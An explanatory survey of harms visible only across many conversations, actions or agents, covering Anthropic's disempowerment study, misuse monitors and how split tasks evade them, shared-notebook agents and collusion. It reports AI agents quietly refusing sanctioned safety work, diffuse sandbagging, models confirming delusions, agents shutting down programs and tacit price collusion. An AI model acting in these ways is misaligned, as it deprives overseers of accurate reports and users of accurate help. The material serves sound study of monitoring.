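In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of gradual harm in real use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show this directly, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it.

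A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each remaining conversation and rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe level:

| Potential harm | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
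| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the model for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations on each scale. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale.

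Some of the ratings depend on repetition. On the scale for value judgements, a conversation is mild if the user occasionally asks for the model's opinion on values, moderate if this happens regularly, and severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model. No single reply can therefore be severe. Nor can a single reply show one pattern that Sharma and colleagues found, in which users had the model write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They often sent the words unchanged and came straight back for the next message. Helping someone word a message is an ordinary service, so a filter that checks each draft separately has no basis for treating the hundredth differently from the first.

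A stateful monitor could count the drafts, but the count alone would cause false alarms. Someone writing in a foreign language might need just as many drafts and still decide for themselves what to say.

Distorted beliefs tended to get worse during a conversation, much as in the spying example. In one group of conversations, users moved from an initial suspicion to elaborate stories of organised persecution over about 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while the model answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Most groups of conversations with this kind of harm escalated in some way. The other two kinds of harm usually stayed at about the same level, with users returning for one verdict or script after another.

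The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had acted on what they had come to believe, such as by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates may be higher, because people don't always come back to tell the model what happened.

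A separate sample of conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings is relevant to the GPT-4o case. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of regretting their actions or value judgements, but above average when users seemed to have acted on false beliefs. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups could therefore learn to confirm delusions, and later feedback from the same users wouldn't correct it.

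Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting replies this way barely raised or lowered the share of disempowering answers.

Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that build up over many replies. It adds that making models less sycophantic would not be enough, because users often ask the model to decide for them and accept its answers.

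### Limits of simulated users

Researchers can't put real people through thousands of conversations that might harm them, and even harmless conversations are expensive to arrange, so many tests use a simulated user. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their simulated conversations by hand. The software that played the user and graded the answers made mistakes in fewer than 5% of the conversations, and those mistakes put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

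So the simulation worked as its designers intended, but their simulated user is unlike most people. It always supplies everything the model needs, never misunderstands and never gives up in frustration, so the researchers believe that real losses are larger. But it also reveals very little at a time, and the model gets no warning that more is coming. Real users often put several requirements in one message, which would make the task easier. Two messages were enough to cause trouble, which partly addresses this concern, though that finding is based on 31 instructions.

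Other tests remove the user's reactions. Li and colleagues replayed recorded messages, so the user's side stayed the same whatever the model answered. Tack and colleagues normally fixed the content of each message in advance. This makes the comparisons cleaner, but a model that asks a good question may get no answer.

Fixed scripts leave out the user's reactions, which matters more for gradual harm. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, users looked for validation, got it and built on it. A fixed script can show whether a model validates a false belief, but not whether the validation would have strengthened the belief and changed the user's next message. A simulated user can react, but its designers must assume how easily people are persuaded, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption. In the spying example, if each reply multiplies the odds by 1.1 instead of 1.2,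 the user's estimate after twenty replies is 26% instead of 67%.

Records of real conversations avoid this assumption. But they can't show what would have happened if the model had answered differently, or whether the user would have come to the same belief without the model.

### Limits of judging a whole conversation

Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

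When a harm is rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimate of how often it occurs. The severe rate for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the judge wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce about 750 false cases, nearly two thirds of the total. The screening step causes undercounting, because it discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone to the judge. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Models also tend to overlook more when they read very long transcripts.

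Even a perfect reader of transcripts would lack some of the evidence. Two people could have identical conversations with a model about leaving a partner. If one was acting on a decision made long before and the other gave in to the model's advice, only the second would be disempowered. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't see dependence that developed over months of short chats. A monitor can similarly miss a harmful plan that a user divides among separate tasks. Anthropic suggests interviewing users, following them over several sessions and running randomised trials.

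## Agent actions that are harmful only when added up

Harm can build up over an agent's actions as well as over a chatbot's replies. In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that let Claude models operate a computer. Four months later, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained why its use is difficult to monitor in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site's interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking clicks on their ads. The click is the same in both cases, so checking it alone can't distinguish them.

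A check of the whole account might catch harm that checks of single actions miss. If an account clicks on the same advertisement 5,000 times in a day, a simple counter will detect it, so the missing check in that case is one on the whole account.

### Why a score for each action loses the pattern

Most monitors of this kind are classifiers, models trained to recognise particular harms. A classifier scores one interaction at a time, and the company then looks for users with many high scores. Sumers and colleagues point out that the score doesn't record what the interaction was about. The company can't tell from 500 low scores that all 500 clicks landed on the same advertisement. Classifiers also tend to find only the harms their developers had in mind, and people can't read all the remaining traffic to look for others.

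Making the classifier more sensitive doesn't solve this. If 1 in 1,000 innocent actions sets off the alarm, an innocent account with 1,000 actions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm.

Adding up the scores looks more promising. Suppose a monitor scores each action from 0 to 10 and raises an alarm at 7. Actions by innocent accounts average 2.0 and actions by click farms average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. No action scores above 5, so the alarm never goes off. But after 100 actions, the average total is 200 for an innocent account and 250 for a click farm. If the scores vary independently, the totals have a standard deviation of 10, so the groups are five standard deviations apart, as in the example of a trait spread across a network.

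The table shows what happens if the company has a million accounts with 100 actions each, and 100 of those accounts are click farms.

| Alarm if the total exceeds | Click farms caught | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 99 | about 6,200 |
| 237 | 90 | about 110 |
| 250 | 50 | probably none |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor catches nearly every click farm, but 98% of the accounts it flags are innocent. An account's total also rises with use, so an innocent account with 150 actions would reach about 300. The monitor therefore has to adjust for the number of actions.

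A bigger problem is that the scores of a real account's actions aren't independent. Someone who tests websites for a living clicks buttons all day and gets a slightly high score every time. Suppose accounts' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. After 100 actions, the totals in each group have a standard deviation of √(10² + 50²) ≈ 51, about the same as the gap between the groups. To flag only 100 innocent accounts, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 390, and would probably catch none of the click farms. Waiting for more actions hardly helps, because the differences among innocent accounts grow as fast as the gap does.

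Adding up suspicious-looking actions works poorly when innocent people have an ongoing reason to take them. For example, a website tester and a click farm may both click many times, so the overseer needs to know what the clicks were for to tell them apart.

### How hierarchical summarisation works

Sumers and colleagues' method, hierarchical summarisation, keeps a short description of each interaction as well as a score:

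1. A language model reads one interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and writes a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. A language model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This describes the different kinds of use, discusses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
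3. The model also assigns the usage to a harm tier, following written definitions with examples. Its instructions tell it to flag clearly harmful use even if no definition covers it.
4. A member of staff reads the usage summary. If it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding what to do.

The random sample is a useful precaution because the model that wrote the summary also chose the citations. The open-ended instruction in the third step also helped the system flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions had not specifically covered. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful use that Sumers and colleagues had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

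Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These ratings cover only the first step. Sumers and colleagues say usage summaries are harder to evaluate because they contain more inferences. They found the usage summaries "highly reliable" in practice and compared the harm tiers with staff decisions, but published no rates of false alarms or missed cases. Staff also opened the underlying interactions only when a usage summary looked suspicious, so this review would rarely uncover misuse that the summaries had missed.

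Another problem with the 98% figure is that raters judged each summary's completeness separately. In the spa example, the hot tub's temperature matters only because another page says that Mei is pregnant. A summary of the first page that left out the temperature could seem complete, but the model writing the usage summary could not then detect the danger.

### Tests of monitors that read more than one action

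*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested hierarchical summarisation. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 tasks in which an agent does something harmful on a computer, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. The standard monitor judged the agent's work step by step, and a task counted as caught if the monitor flagged any step.

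In one task, the agent had to copy someone's photos "stealthily" so that they could be stolen later. The agent made a folder and copied the pictures into it. A monitor that read only the agent's commands classified this as legitimate, but a monitor that also read the task and the agent's reasoning flagged it.

The paper's two versions report different gains from hierarchical summarisation. In the first, the method raised the share of tasks caught by 3.9 percentage points, or only two of the 52 tasks. The second version, from September 2025, adds newer models and reports gains of up to 13%, with larger gains for a stronger monitor. Its standard monitors caught about 77% of the harmful tasks on average.

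Neither version shows whether the method is good at finding click farms. The monitoring score counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Most of the tasks also began with a plainly harmful instruction, whereas each of a click farm's requests looks innocent on its own.

*Sequentially contextual harm* is harm that an overseer can identify only by considering several instructions or actions together. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested monitors on 50 agent tasks of this kind, including fraud and harassment. In up to 86% of cases, the monitors correctly identified whether a series of requests had a malicious purpose. They did much better when they could read the overall harmful instruction. Combining several monitors didn't reliably help, and neither did using a more capable model, which conflicts with the second version of CUAHarm.

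A more recent benchmark, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), measures how much a monitor gains from seeing the conversation history. It compares monitors on 582 conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of requests and 583 harmless ones. It sets the alarm thresholds so that at most 10% of the harmless conversations raise an alarm.

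They also asked whether the first alarm came at a useful time. In one conversation, the agent commits in message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and sends stolen passwords in message 68. An alarm before message 25 interrupts an agent that hasn't done anything harmful, and an alarm after message 68 is too late to prevent the theft.

| What the monitor did | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm at a useful time |
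|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Read everything so far and judged the purpose of the requests | 96% | 17% |
| Read everything so far and judged the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picked out quotations from the history and scored those | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history helped the monitors catch more misuse, but the one that judged the overall purpose usually raised the alarm too early, often in response to a user's message just before the agent did anything harmful. That monitor also did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 52%, when the harmful instruction came from a web page or an email instead of the user. Judging the agent's latest action in light of the full history raised the AUC to 98.5%.

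With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the latest action flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, though a company may still want to know that someone made the request.

A language model wrote all the agents' replies in this benchmark, so real conversations may be harder or easier to judge. The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, even the monitor that caught 96% could raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

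### Comparing activity across accounts

A usage summary for one account can't reveal a pattern that appears only across many accounts. Such a pattern can arise even if the agents don't communicate or influence one another, though doing so can cause further problems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate tool that Anthropic has for finding these patterns. A language model notes the topic of each conversation. A program then groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can browse the groups without knowing in advance what they are looking for.

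Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can find related requests that use different words. In one case, it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Clio is cheap to run, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, but it analyses them in batches after they end. It also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

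Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares accounts while the agents are still working. They found that ordinary monitors catch harmful tasks much less often when the work is split across accounts. Their stateful monitor handles each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
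2. A second model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A program compares the embedding, e, with the centre, c, of each existing cluster by calculating e · c. The request joins the cluster with the highest value, or starts a new one if every value is too low.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. If the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those entries along with the new request and decides whether to refuse it.

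Suppose k is 5 and the threshold is 2.0. Five related requests with scores of 0.45, 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.38 add up to 2.06, so the language model reviews them, although the ordinary monitor would not have flagged any of them. Brown and colleagues also require k entries to exceed a minimum score. Since only the k highest scores count, a harmless cluster doesn't trigger a review just because it contains thousands of requests with low scores. But larger clusters are more likely to contain a few high scores by chance.

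Comparing a request with the cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model is also rarely needed, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues mixed harmful campaigns with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if it had at least one refusal.

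| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, its slowest detections took 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. At that setting, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns, with false alarms in 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 9.01% when it caught as many.

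These are improvements, but a false-alarm rate of 4.30% is still high. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor would interrupt about 1,170 harmless ones. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, though the table doesn't show this clearly because the false-alarm rates differ. Real services may well have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a newer model might judge the evidence better.

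The stateful monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse versions of the same jailbreak across accounts. *Magnet* (2026) also proposes tracking each user or organisation across sessions, though it notes that splitting up a task doesn't help against every model.

### Grouping innocent users with guilty ones

A monitor that looks for similar requests from many accounts can wrongly link people who are acting independently. For example, thirty students with the same homework may send an AI system nearly identical requests within an hour, and their accounts could look to the monitor like those in the search-engine case.

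*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a safeguard for settings such as online ratings. A program first measures how far the overall result in each period departs from normal, without looking at who took part. It then checks which accounts repeatedly took part in the unusual periods. A burst of five-star reviews may only mean that a restaurant was on television, and an account that posts every week may belong to a keen reviewer. The evidence of coordination is stronger when the same accounts appear in one unusual burst after another.

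How much a grouping error matters depends on what the company does with the result. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone, and staff investigate first. Brown and colleagues' monitor has to decide within moments, so it could refuse an innocent person's request partly because of what other users had asked.

Looking at many conversations together can also help people that other monitors wrongly flag. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a language model's ratings of the same conversations. They found groups of false alarms, including requests for help with CVs and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

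### Keeping records long enough to compare them

A company can combine evidence over time only if someone keeps it. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and linking records makes it more powerful. When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a small group could make someone identifiable. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this protection off and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results.

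This became a commercial dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos-class models and required that all prompts and replies be kept for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode Anthropic's existing agreements not to keep data from certain business customers, who couldn't opt out. Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards, and espionage campaigns may show up only in a larger body of traffic.

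Business customers objected, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its most advanced models without retaining customers' prompts and replies. A day after OpenAI gave details, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said his company was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would leave the data on infrastructure the customers control. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that Douglas said both companies believed in monitoring across requests, because unusual activity is easier to detect over hours or days. In September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had reversed its data retention policy.

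The companies have changed their plans for storing the data, but they haven't given up on monitoring requests together. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page that lists Claude Mythos 5.2 among the models needing extra safeguards, still calls for monitoring over "a retained window of usage data". Storing the records with the customer reduces what Anthropic's staff could see or leak, but software still has to read the prompts. Storing them there may also make it harder to compare requests across customers, since a monitor on one company's servers can't check them against another company's unless some information leaves those servers.

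### Activity spread over several providers

Companies already use combined evidence to find misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic described a risk score that it calculates from a person's or group's activity across its chatbot, coding tool and API. The score takes into account the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

The largest case of this kind that Anthropic has described involves distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is often legitimate, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but the average was fewer than 700 per account, which wouldn't necessarily stand out.

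One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many ordinary customers might write a prompt like that. The pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also relied on evidence beyond the prompts, such as shared payment methods, internet addresses and the timing of requests. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running.

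One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Blocking everyone who used the network would have affected those customers too. Some of the traffic also went through other companies' cloud platforms.

A provider can add up only the activity it sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. If those models came from different companies, each company's monitor would have only some of the evidence, however well it combined its own records.

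Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing indicators exposes less about users than sharing whole conversations would, but leaves out much of the context that helps distinguish a website tester from a click farm. Even within one company, some links between groups require a person's judgement to identify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of cybercriminals that used different tools and seemed separate. Investigators compared the groups' methods and aims and concluded that they belonged to the same operation.

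These company reports are good evidence that combining records can expose misuse that isn't visible in single requests. But they describe selected successes and give no figures for how many campaigns went unnoticed or how many innocent users lost their accounts.

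## Groups of agents that behave unlike any member

The accounts in a click farm do the same harm whether or not they affect one another, so a monitor can find them by comparing their records. But when agents share notes or compete in a market, each agent's actions change what the others do, and testing each agent alone misses that influence.

Suppose each of ten agents has a 1% chance of deciding to give up on a task. If they work separately, the chance that all ten give up is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If they share a log and copy any decision to give up that they find there, one such decision makes all ten give up, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. An agent tested alone would give up 1% of the time in both cases.

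### A decision that spread through a shared notebook

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an incident of this kind. Researchers had assigned several Claude agents to a controlled safety experiment that tested whether harmful training data could get past a monitor. The agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to an automated scoring program. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress through the scores, datasets and summaries.

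The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that its task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. The agent accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and later agents followed it. The scores continued to look normal. Three days later someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

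The scoring program graded only what the agents submitted, so it could not evaluate a technique that nobody had looked for. Still, the problem was largely a missing check. The decision was written plainly in the notebook, so a program that read each new entry could have flagged it on the first day. Anthropic was more concerned about future cases, where fewer people may be involved and agents may not write down their reasons.

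Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than a failure of alignment. Anthropic had asked for new ways to make models misaligned, and it isn't obvious that a model should agree to that. On this view, an agent that is going to refuse should be free to say so openly. The first agent wrote down its refusal, but in a place where no person was looking.

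### Small shortfalls across many tasks

Anthropic's report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The first is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs a little below its ability across much of a company's safety research. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, contrasts this passive lack of effort with targeted sabotage, the second item on the list.

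The report argues that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging. A moderate slowdown would do no critical harm, a severe one would be noticeable in the project as a whole, and human researchers are still closely involved and sceptical of what the models produce.

The second of these claims is partly right, because small shortfalls add up, just as a trait spread across a network does. Suppose the quality of a model's work varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, and holding back lowers quality by 5 points on every task. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the average has a standard error of about 0.63 points, so the drop would be obvious to anyone who knew the model's average at full effort.

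In new research, nobody knows that average, so if every copy of a model holds back from the start, its lower average looks like the limit of its ability. Reading individual records doesn't help much either. According to Mowshowitz, automated monitors pick out the most worrying records of agents' work, and Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 of them a week. A record is unlikely to be picked out for a shortfall of 5 points.

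The notebook incident gives some support to both sides. Someone noticed the slowdown, consistent with the report's argument, but only because they had an idea of how fast the work should go. According to the commentary, sceptical researchers still need a reason to look closely, and a healthy score removes that reason. Mowshowitz expects deliberate sandbagging to be caught over time but is less confident about catching a model that simply lacks motivation, a problem Mowshowitz thinks already occurs to some extent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for the outside evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only the report itself, so they couldn't compare its argument with the agents' logs.

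### A group preference that single agents lack

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied how agents influence one another in a much simpler setting, called the naming game:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, typically of 24.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list, such as the letters Q and M, without seeing the other's choice.
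3. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.
4. Each agent remembers its last few rounds, and the program picks another pair.

The agents ran on Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody told them they belonged to a larger population. Even so, populations settled on a single name that nearly all their agents used.

The researchers measured bias in two ways. Individual bias is how often an agent with an empty memory chooses each name. Collective bias is how often populations settle on each name. If single agents had no preference and only luck decided the outcome, each of two names would win in about half the populations.

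With all 26 letters on the list, single agents favoured A and populations settled on A, so testing one agent would have predicted the result. But Ashery and colleagues also found collective bias where single agents showed none. The table shows the outcomes for lists of two names, with 40 populations each.

| Names on the list | Most frequent winner | Populations that settled on it |
|---|---|---|
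| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

Luck can't explain the other three results, but the result for F and J is only weak evidence of bias, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

A collective bias can arise without an individual one if agents react unevenly to what happens in the game. As an illustration, suppose 12 agents start with Q and 12 with M. Whenever two agents with different names meet, one of them switches, and 55% of the time it is the one using Q. The number of agents using M then drifts up and down until it reaches 0 or 24. For a population of N agents that starts evenly split, the standard formula for such a random walk gives

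chance that everyone ends up with M = 1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)^(N/2)).

With 24 agents this is about 92%, and with 100 agents it is above 99.99%. An agent with an empty memory could still choose Q and M equally often.

A tester could find the uneven reaction in a single agent by giving it an invented history of failed rounds, so in that sense the check on individual agents was just incomplete. But the tester would have to think of the right history, and a 55% tendency to switch looks negligible until someone calculates or simulates its effect on a population.

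Ashery and colleagues also added agents that kept using a different name whatever the others did. Once this minority was large enough, the whole population switched to its name. The size needed varied between models. The choice between Q and M is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that harmful preferences spread as easily.

### Groups that do better or worse than their members

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested newer agents on more realistic work. It warns that harmless quirks in single agents could compound into unwanted outcomes for a group. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared a forum to discuss and review each other's findings.

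*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of the study, gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. Agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws and wrote about 6.5 million tokens. The group with the forum found 266 and wrote about 27 million. The group wrote roughly a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

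Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The group's members had chosen where to look and had started to specialise. A test that gives one agent one directory can't measure their ability to do this.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar effect in a real attack by OpenAI agents. Some agents used attack methods that others had posted on a shared message board, which made them more capable than they would have been alone. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

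Groups can also reach worse decisions than a single agent would. Suppose three agents are choosing between two suppliers, A and B. All three know the same two advantages of A, and each knows one advantage of B that the others don't. Each agent counts two advantages for A and one for B, so they vote unanimously for A. But together they know of three advantages for B and only two for A. Every agent judged its own evidence correctly, so an overseer who checked them one by one would find no mistake.

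In Anthropic's tests of this problem, most groups had trouble combining what their members knew. The best accuracy was about 85%, lower than that of a single agent with all the information. Making agents more sceptical led groups to dismiss members who were right, while agents left open to persuasion were easier to manipulate.

In another experiment, agents had conflicting goals. More capable agents sometimes locked accounts or shut down programs before working out where the conflict came from. Their skill at tasks had evidently improved faster than their ability to get along with other agents, so agents that scored better on individual tasks could do more damage to the group.

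### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers usually collude by agreeing to keep prices high. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two sellers offer an identical item that costs them $4. Ten customers each buy one from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than $10. If both sellers charge $10, each sells five and makes $30. A seller that cuts its price to $9 gets all ten customers and makes $50, so competition should drive prices down. But if each seller uses a program that immediately matches the other's price, a cut to $9 brings in no extra customers and lowers each seller's profit to $25, so neither has a reason to cut.

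Neither program contains an instruction to collude, and a price-matching rule looks competitive on its own. Schwartz (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, calls such programs "gullible" pricing algorithms. Millions of online retailers can set one up with a few clicks. Schwartz argues that these algorithms can reliably collude by accident and that antitrust law, which focuses on human agreement or intent, doesn't cover them even when courts interpret it broadly.

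Earlier research concentrated on algorithms that learn. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price will bring in the long run, and updates it after every round. To measure collusion they used

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

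which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. In the example above, if the competitive price is $5, the competitive profit is $5 each and the monopoly profit $30. Two sellers charging $8 would make $20 each, a profit gain of (20 − 5)/(30 − 5) = 0.6. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had taught them to.

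It was unclear how much this mattered outside the laboratory. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. A language model needs no special training to set prices. When Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete in a similar market, the agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small changes to innocent-looking phrases in the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

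Anthropic's 2026 experiments found collusion among newer agents too. The agents didn't need to talk to one another, because they could coordinate through public signals such as posted prices. A monitor that searches the agents' messages for an agreement would miss this kind of collusion.

### Auditing one seller at a time

High prices in a market look like a clear case of a property that belongs to the group. Yet Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a regulator could detect algorithmic collusion by auditing each seller separately. Their method relies on regret, a measure of how much more a seller could have earned:

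regret = (total profit from the best single price − actual total profit) / number of rounds.

To calculate it, the auditor keeps the other seller's prices as they were and works out what each alternative price would have brought in. The table shows the results for the market with two sellers, ten customers and a cost of $4.

| Both sellers charge | Profit each | Best price in hindsight | Profit at that price | Regret |
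|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $9 | $50 | $20 |
| $8 | $20 | $7 | $30 | $10 |
| $6 | $10 | $5 or $6 | $10 | $0 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |

At high prices, each seller keeps passing up a profitable price cut, and that shows in its own regret. The seller may have a good reason, since a cut could start a price war that costs more than the cut gains. Regret excludes this risk by design, because the threat of a price war keeps prices high. The auditor doesn't have to find messages between the sellers or compare their programs, and it makes no difference whether a language model or a simple rule set the prices.

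The simple version of regret has a loophole. Suppose both sellers charge $8 on odd days and $6 on even days. Each makes $20 and then $10, an average of $15. If one seller had charged $7 every day while the other kept alternating, it would have made $30 on odd days and nothing on even days, also an average of $15. Charging $6 every day would have earned it $20 and $10, and any other fixed price would have earned less. No fixed price beats alternating, so regret is zero even though both sellers charge $8 half the time.

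Hartline and colleagues use a stricter measure, calibrated regret, which closes this loophole. The auditor takes all the days on which the seller charged a particular price and looks for a better price on those days alone. On the $8 days, a price of $7 would have made $30 instead of $20. That is a regret of $10 on half the days, or $5 a day on average, so the seller fails the audit.

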